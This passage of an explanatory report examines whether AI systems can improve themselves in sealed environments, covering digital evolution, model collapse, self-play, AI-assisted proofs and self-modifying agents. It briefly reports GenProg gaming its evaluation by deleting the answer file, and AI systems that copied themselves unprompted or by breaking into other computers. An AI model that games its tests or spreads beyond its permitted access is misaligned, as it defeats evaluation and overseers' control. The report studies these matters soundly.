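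In the full method, selection depended only on the simulator and the earlier champions, but the variation drew on outside knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini had been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, its instructions included a short manual for the game's language with an example warrior, and humans had designed the starting warriors. Kumar and colleagues note that random mutation could replace the model in principle, but that most random changes produce broken programs, and prior knowledge like the model's can speed up a search by orders of magnitude. Ray dealt with the same problem by choosing instructions that tolerate random changes. The result therefore supports the idea that a sealed system can develop if it starts with a model trained on human text and code, but offers much less support for one that starts from nothing.

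In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial life research has spent too long in closed worlds that researchers designed. They propose using language-model agents with lasting memory in open worlds instead. Any novelty from such agents would be hard to attribute to evolution alone.

### Larger worlds without language models

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior* (2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, returns to evolution without an objective or reward signal. Its simulations had populations of more than 60,000 agents, compared with 400 in Geb. The agents have neural networks, and those that collect enough resources survive and reproduce. They evolved behaviours that nobody had specified, including foraging by sight, travelling long distances for resources and preying on other agents.

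*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, from the Kempner Institute, describes experiments that varied the agents' senses and the size of their world. It identifies rich sensory input and large, stable environments as key to behaviour such as long-distance gathering. Some behaviours appeared only when the world and population were large enough. That fits Adams and colleagues' cellular automata, which lasted longer in wider environments, and it shows that computing power matters at least as a means of making a world big. The experiments don't settle whether such a world keeps innovating. Tierra also produced an impressive list of behaviours, but such a list doesn't show that new ones will keep appearing.

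### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, drew on this history in a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as the experimenters did in Digital Red Queen. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment without human control. Their example from digital evolution is Tierra, as Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

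The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that evolution doesn't by itself make AI selfish or dangerous. That depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Dogs and wheat evolved under human selection without becoming a threat.

The biologists reply that breeding AI differs from breeding animals. Farmers have selected for traits that don't affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken their control. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can easily miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied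 themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this copying did not come from evolution, but think it could turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem.

People who evolve programs have had trouble even with simple ones. *The artificial life lesson* recounts how GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, earned perfect scores by deleting the file that held the correct answers. When the researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced a program that slept forever. Sealing the environment does not prevent such failures, because they come from how the programs are evaluated.

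Sealing a system doesn't determine whether its builders choose what survives in it. Tierra was an ecosystem inside a closed program, and Ray didn't choose what survived once it was running. The same is true if builders seal a population of AI agents and let the survivors reproduce, but these organisms are far more capable. Whatever evolves will be good at surviving in the box, whether or not it is useful to the builders.

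Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurements. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model has become able to evolve. The assessment would also have to weigh capability, because Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor had everything that evolution requires and was harmless.

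## Experiments with AI systems that learn from their own output

The warriors in Digital Red Queen got much of their skill from a language model trained on human text and code. Most experiments in which AI systems learn from their own output depend on human input in a similar way. Researchers tend to stress the part of the process that ran by itself, but for a sealed system, what they supplied at the start and what they never let the system change matter just as much.

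### Self-play in Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, is a clear example of a system that learned with almost no outside input. Unlike the original AlphaGo, it trained on no human games and began by playing random moves against itself. For each position, a single neural network gave a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search program used these outputs to explore likely continuations, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked. After the game, training adjusted the network to match the moves the search had favored and the result determined by the rules of Go, which in turn improved later searches.

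AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It then beat that version by 100 games to none. Self-play helped partly because the opponent was always about as strong as the learner, so the games were never hopeless or trivial.

DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the method of scoring a finished game, the network's design and the search procedure. They also built in the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the value of a position. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the learning algorithm was designed by humans and stayed fixed. The gains compounded only in the sense that a stronger network produced better training games, and the system never found a better way to learn. Training needed no outside input once it began, so it could have run in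 a sealed environment.

### Model collapse

The rules of Go determine whether a learner has won each game, but a language model trained to reproduce another model's text gets no comparable feedback. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of repeating this kind of training. They trained a small model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They gave each generation the same opening passage about medieval church towers, and the ninth responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

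They called this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, much as rare colours vanish from the bag of balls. Each model also makes its own errors, which the next model learns as if they were facts. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every generation's training.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to all the earlier data, including the original human data, instead of replacing it. This held for models of text, images and molecules.

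A simple case shows why. Suppose that a model is a single number, an estimate of some true quantity, and that each generation learns from an equally large batch of noisy measurements. The first generation measures the real quantity, and its squared error averages 1. If every later generation measures only its predecessor's estimate, each adds a fresh error of the same size, so the average squared error after *n* generations is *n*. If each generation instead averages all the batches so far, the fresh error from generation *k* counts for only 1/*k* as much. The average squared error is then

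1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

After ten generations the error is 1.55 instead of 10, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After *n* generations the original batch is 1/*n* of the data, but it still keeps the error from growing without limit.

This remedy suits a sealed system because the builders can lock the original data in with the model. But it only limits the damage. In this example, the error never falls below the first generation's, so the later generations add no information about the real quantity.

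Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on von Neumann's threshold, cite a more pessimistic result by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving a model. The two results are compatible. If one example in a hundred comes from a source with a consistent bias, the average stays off by a hundredth of that bias however many examples there are. The error remains bounded but stops shrinking as data is added. This matters for a laboratory that plans to keep collecting data, and much less for a sealed system, which cannot collect more real data.

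Work in 2025 and 2026 found that a loop can stagnate or fail even when nobody replaces real data with synthetic data. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside check. New information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round made it rise again. The models' weights did not change, so the experiment shows stagnation, not model collapse in the original sense.

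Even a reliable judge does not guarantee that a model will keep improving. In an experiment by Lin, also described by Chen and colleagues, models learned to write code from a reward for code that worked. Their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero. Two standard techniques for keeping a model close to its earlier self did not prevent this. The reward was correct throughout, so the training process caused the collapse.

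Some methods improve a model without an outside judge. One has the model answer unlabelled questions, check its own answers, and train on those that pass, which improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. Another improved code generation by training a model on its own sampled answers without filtering them. The sharpening that Huang and colleagues described could explain such gains. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question where these gains stop.

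### Models that set their own problems

A language model can play against itself if something takes the place of the rules of Go. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, uses a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. One model both sets and solves the problems. As the proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. As the solver, it must predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. The interpreter then checks the answer.

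The solver earns a reward for correct answers. If it succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − *s*, or nothing if *s* is zero. The proposer therefore earns the most from problems that are very hard but not impossible. The interpreter discards programs that crash or give different outputs on different runs, because their answers would be meaningless.

Two models, each with 7 billion weights, practised on problems they made themselves, starting from one example, a program that returns its input. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 points for the model specialised in code. Neither model practised on mathematics problems during the run.

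The developers call this learning from zero data, but "zero data" refers only to the practice problems. Both models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including mathematics. The problems they set themselves may therefore have taught them to use knowledge they already had. Chen and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about this kind of training in general, and some researchers think it mostly brings out ability that models already have.

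R-Zero, also from 2025, dispenses with the interpreter. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share *p* of its attempts agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|.

The reward for a problem is highest when half the attempts at it agree. It falls to 0.2 when nine out of ten agree, because the problem is then too easy for the model to learn much from it. A model with 4 billion weights trained this way gained 6.4 points on mathematics tests.

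The method has a built-in weakness. As the Solver improves, the Challenger finds harder problems, on which the Solver's most common answer is less likely to be right. The accuracy of these answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so a growing share of the training rewarded mistakes. The loop that Wang and colleagues measured has the same design, and it declined after a few rounds.

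Absolute Zero avoids this problem because a program's output is the same however hard it is to predict. The interpreter limits what the system can practise, though, because it can check claims about what programs do but not an essay or a medical diagnosis.

Later systems vary both the source of the problems and the judge of the solutions. Agent0 trains one agent to devise tasks and another to solve them with tools, again without outside examples. Other methods divide the models into populations that grade each other, which makes a model less likely to reward errors it cannot detect. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic study that identifies two conditions for sustaining self-play: a filter on the problems that enter training, and a reward with some connection to reality. If either fails, self-play collapses by default. These conditions are close to Schaul's requirements of broad coverage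 and aligned feedback.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that improvement is strongest with formal proof checkers, followed by program tests, learned judges and, last, a model's own confidence. They present this as a pattern rather than a measured law. A model's confidence is a poor signal because rewarding it reinforces the mistakes that the model is surest about.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

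DeepMind's AlphaProof comes close to the sealed theorem prover that Schaul imagined. According to the Korean newspaper report *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (Dong-Ilbo, 2025), DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into the language of the proof checker Lean. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them, much as AlphaZero learned from its games. When it faces a difficult problem, it also writes millions of variations and practises on those.

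AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean's language beforehand. The system also depended on Lean's library of existing results, and had to prove from scratch anything the library lacked. Its builders could put the checker, the library and the 80 million statements inside a sealed environment.

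AlphaEvolve, another system in the newspaper's report, works on problems of finding the largest or smallest possible value. A language model writes many candidate solutions as code, the system keeps the best 10%, and the model builds on them, over tens of thousands of rounds. In tests on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on some.

The proofs of autumn 2026 came from much less tidy setups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI ran groups of agents on an unreleased model. The agents could run code, exchange messages within their group and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the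 proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

OpenAI's staff made several decisions that shaped the search. They had some groups of agents try to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others try to prove that they can break down. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem that leaves out the fluid's viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used an AI coding tool to combine the groups' most useful ideas, and switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and finished their proof about 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

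Much of this would fit inside a sealed environment. A stored copy of the internet could serve as a library, and a program could combine the groups' ideas without help. The staff's choices supplied little information, although their decision to concentrate on one problem may have mattered a great deal. The newer model, however, came from training outside the run. Schaul's prover learns from every result Lean returns, but OpenAI's account does not show that Lean's results guided the search, since the formal check came after the agents had found their argument.

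The agents' library also contained an important part of the solution. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used, in which an outside force drives the fluid towards breakdown.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of the proof, which took him and Claude about six weeks. The account starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps.

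A 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov settles a question similar to the Riemann Hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a calculus technique with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

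Lean was a reliable check on the result, partly because a small core program, the kernel, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. But Lean can only confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to make sure that this is the intended statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library. In a sealed prover, a wrongly stated conjecture would earn points like any other, and nobody could correct it afterwards.

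An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis had much less human direction. In August 2026, according to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches, while its human supervisors did little more than encourage it. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic says that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check the result. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied it, and another employee worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for the same approaches to prove the full hypothesis, and the proof in November took a different route.

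These cases are strong evidence that a system can discover a great deal from a fixed library and a lot of computation. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the quasi-Riemann proof used "a lot of things that people had toyed with", which fits the distinction between having information and being able to use it. The cases are much weaker evidence of self-improvement, because none of the accounts describes a model that improved by learning from the proofs it had just found.

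Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the abilities AI systems have shown in mathematics do not extend far beyond it and other abstract fields such as coding, where answers are easy to check.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries to improve the software around a language model without changing the model. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proofs that are impractical for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with a test of how well a coding agent solves programming problems after changing its own code.

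The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
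4. The child tries ten programming tasks, and takes on more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix problems in real Python projects. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and view or replace whole files. Over 80 iterations and about two weeks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. That was comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, though commercial agents did better.

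The improvements were sensible engineering changes. The agents learned to view part of a file, to replace a specific piece of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. They also began to consider earlier attempts when making new ones.

Two comparison runs each removed one part of the design. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents never wrote any. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other run had no archive and built every change on the latest version that could still edit code, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such setbacks. Two ancestors of its best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, but later versions outscored them all.

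The scores may overstate the agents' progress, because the system selected agents partly on the same tasks that it used to report that progress. On Polyglot, a second benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided selection. On the whole benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. The remaining gain seems real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original agent's 20.0%.

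Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolved code with other language models. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23.0% with the original code and 33.0% with the evolved code, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% and 59.5%. The choice of model therefore made a difference of more than 26 points to the same evolved code. The DGM's agents could not change the model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers left agents that train new models to future work.

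Other systems have changed how agents are evaluated. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by all its descendants, because an agent with a modest score may still have descendants that score well. Zhang and colleagues, writing on introspection, mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets evaluators evolve along with agents within limited periods to keep the scores stable.

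Letting agents add to their own toolkits does not guarantee that they improve. On SkillsBench, a test of written procedures that agents can load and follow, human-written procedures raised success rates by 16.2 points. Chen and colleagues report that procedures written by language models gave no measurable benefit.

### Agents that rewrite how they improve

The DGM relies on the fact that its agents both earn their scores and change themselves by writing code, so an agent with a better score is likely to be better at changing itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that improves at poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. The DGM also relies on a human-written procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change.

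A hyperagent is a single program that contains one agent to do the task and another to make the changes, and it can rewrite both. The researchers kept the DGM's archive and ran each experiment five times, reporting the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

The other tasks were further from programming. In one, an agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. Accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%. In another, an agent wrote the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rules for walking forward, and the researchers then tested them on rules for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The best agents nearly always wrote rules that taught the robot to jump, while a version of the DGM that people had adapted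 to the task often wrote rules that taught it only to stand tall.

When the original change-making agent made every change, the scores were 0% on papers and 0.213 on robots. Without an archive, they were 0% and 0.116. The hand-adapted DGM scored much higher, with 59% and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant.

The rise from zero to 71% overstates the gain. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and an existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 63%.

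Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had them mark solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a new task. To isolate the skill, they kept the change-making part fixed. After 50 iterations, the best agents it produced scored 0.630, while the original change-making agent still produced only agents that scored zero. Transferring only the change-making part gave 0.620, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.100. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from a better way of making changes.

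The hyperagents had developed two general habits, keeping a record of scores across generations and writing notes to consult later. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that one generation was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that another was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

This is evidence of improvement at improving, but there was little sign of acceleration. Earlier experience got hyperagents to a plateau sooner but did not clearly raise it. In a longer test of 200 iterations, in which every part could change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 on the marking task and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced ones had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their change-making part frozen, so the extra iterations and the freedom to change every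 part added almost nothing.

The fixed parts of the system are a likely reason for the plateau. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the way the system chose parents. The researchers fixed these parts for stability and safety, and to isolate the effect of self-modification. They acknowledge that the results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In preliminary tests, agents could change how the system chose parents, which seemed feasible, but they still could not change the scoring.

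### What came from outside

The table compares what people supplied to each system. "Nothing" in the third column means that no new information about the task arrived after the start. Several of those runs could in principle take place in a sealed environment.

| System | Supplied before the start | Arrived during the run | Judge | What the system could not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules of Go, network design, search method | Nothing | Rules of Go | Rules, learning algorithm |
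| Shumailov's nine generations | A trained language model, Wikipedia text | Nothing | None | Training procedure |
| Absolute Zero | A trained language model, one example program | Nothing | Python interpreter | Interpreter, reward rules |
| R-Zero | A trained language model | Nothing | The Solver's most common answer | Voting and reward rules |
| AlphaProof | About 80 million statements, Lean's library | Competition problems that people had translated | Lean | Lean's rules |
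| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | A trained model, a stored copy of the internet, the problem | Staff decisions, a newer model | Lean, after the search | The problem, Lean's rules |
| Alpöge and Claude | A trained model, published mathematics | Alpöge's direction | Lean | The hypothesis, Lean's rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A trained model, a first agent, coding tasks | Nothing | Benchmark tests | Model, benchmark, choice of parents |
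| Hyperagents | A trained model, a first agent, tasks in several fields | Nothing | Benchmark scores | Model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents |

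## What AI laboratories bring in from outside

AlphaGo Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine could have run in a sealed environment once their builders had set them up. The companies that build the leading AI models, by contrast, buy, hire and download all year round. Several writers think they must, because an isolated project would fall behind the others.

### The argument from the economy

Hall rejected the bootstrap fallacy, but he argued in *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, that an AI trying to improve on its own would lose to one that traded. The economist Robin Hanson had debated a similar question with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson doubted that one isolated project could outgrow a world of firms that trade with one another.

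Hall imagines a single AI that is as good at research as one person. He estimates that 30,000 people work on the relevant science, and supposes that together they improve AI as fast as the chip industry improves chips. If the AI spends a tenth of its resources on the same research, it improves by about 0.0002% a year. It would improve far faster by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware. Practice at designing chips wouldn't change this, because Intel keeps improving too. Hall says buying hardware is still better if the AI spends all its resources on improving itself and the research takes only 300 people. By the same arithmetic, it would improve by 0.2% a year, while chips at the time were improving by 40% or more.

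This depends heavily on the AI being alone. In Hall's other example, the 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on renting servers for the 30,000 copies of the AI that replace them. Cheaper chips and better software then raise the number of human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade. Hall treats this as an upper limit that bottlenecks would prevent anyone from reaching. But the copies buy only hardware and supply their own ideas, so his case for trade is much stronger for chips than for knowledge.

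Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* focuses on hardware. It cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that Intel already improves itself, since its chips run the computers that help design its next chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding adds that even a company like Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. He argues that if a million times as many agents worked on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress, so the question for him is whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

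Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the argument a mathematical form. He defines a ratio,

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio *R* is above one and fade if it is below. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 alone, and each gets another 0.5 from the other's papers, tools and former employees. Each then has a ratio of 1.2, so its gains compound. If one seals itself off, its ratio falls back to 0.7 and its gains fade. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real laboratory, so the model shows only how isolation could stop compounding growth.

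In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of what a system must know about real work is tacit. Nobody has written it down, and developers learn it by putting a system to use and seeing where it fails. Self-driving cars improved slowly partly because companies had to gather experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. A sealed laboratory would lose this source of knowledge, which would matter a great deal for medicine or driving and very little for mathematics.

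### A laboratory that needs only computing power

AI research may be closer to mathematics than to driving, since researchers can check much of their work on a computer, as in Yudkowsky's virtual world. A leading laboratory already has a large library and many artificial researchers, so it might need little from outside except computing power. Anthropic comes close to this view, writing that the present trend, "given enough compute", points to an AI that can design its own successor, though it adds that this is not inevitable. Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, went further in a Der Spiegel interview, saying that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*).

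This reply concedes Vinding's point about hardware. A laboratory that lost its chip suppliers would soon stop growing. But a seal that kept out all new data could still let in chips and electricity. Schmidhuber, however, doesn't expect such a laboratory to achieve full self-improvement. He thinks the major advance will come when robots can operate the machines that people use today and build more robots.

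### The inputs in 2026

Laboratories currently take in much more than computing power.

- Chips and electricity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Outside money pays for part of the industry's spending. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said AI revenues don't sustain it and called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing.
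- Human text and other records. Google listed public web documents, code, images, audio and video as training data for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The knowledge of its October 2026 model, Gemini 4 Argon, stops in March 2026, as thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.
- Training environments. These are simulated workplaces or software projects in which a model practises and receives a score. Laboratories write some and buy others from specialist firms. Agents are still poor at making them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's internal figures, puts their success rate at 29% for building training and evaluation environments.
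- Expert graders. Google's list also includes human preference data, which comes from people who compare a model's answers. Laboratories pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems and mark solutions in their own fields.
- User feedback. People who use a model reveal what they want from it and where it fails, which is the knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.
- Physical experiments. Research on AI itself needs few of them, but drug discovery needs many.

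Outsiders can't tell how much new human work goes into a leading model. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declines to name its five largest sources of new human-generated data, citing safety and security.

### How much of the research AI does

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while humans remained involved, with no significant end-to-end acceleration. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April, so about 88% still needed a person's contribution. An internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, about 30% faster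 than the 0.091 before. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with either no speed-up or a modest one. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power. The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors under human oversight.

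Both statements can be true. If research keeps getting harder, AI help might be keeping progress from slowing, and the trend would look unchanged. Google had also released three more Gemini 4 models by then. But Kavukcuoglu offered no measurement, and self-improvement is part of what Sekhon tells investors. The report is better evidence for the period it covers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious than Kavukcuoglu, saying in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

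Evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes an 11-week review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. No measured task ran without supervision.

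In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae reports that the researchers who handle the first stage of training credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said his own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

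### An open-ended test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether agents can do the rest of the job. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computers for experiments and full access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

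Both were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. They dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both runs ended with more than half of the usage budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

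Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and both companies have since released stronger models. The failures are still informative about isolation. The agents had access to the whole web, so they didn't lack information. They also had criticism, because AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later identified and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. People had given them good questions, but they lacked the judgement to see when an answer was good enough, so more access to the outside world would probably not have helped them much.

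Published research shows a similar division of labour. A survey by Chen and colleagues sorted self-improvement methods by who or what checks the changes. In almost all of them, an automatic signal such as a test result selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Methods in which a model criticises its own work without any outside signal have become rare because they were unreliable. Newer systems check the work against a program's output, a search result or a solver. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what leading laboratories choose to publish, so the survey may be missing the most closed loops.

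### Using an input and needing it

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers take the spread of AI through laboratories as evidence that fully automated research is on its way. Others could take the 88% of code changes that involve people as evidence that it is far off. Both views infer what laboratories need from what they use. But as Hall's accountant shows, a firm buys whatever is cheaper to buy than to make, even when it could make it. Laboratories may hire graders because graders are cheap compared with chips. They may also keep people in the process out of caution. Google, for example, has a person check every code change before release.

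Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in practice. Removing an input and observing the effect would give better evidence. Google could let a random sample of agents' changes go into a test copy of its software without human edits, then compare the results with the edited versions. If the edits rarely mattered, people would be making them out of habit or as a precaution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's first report on the subject, reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. It doesn't report how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention.

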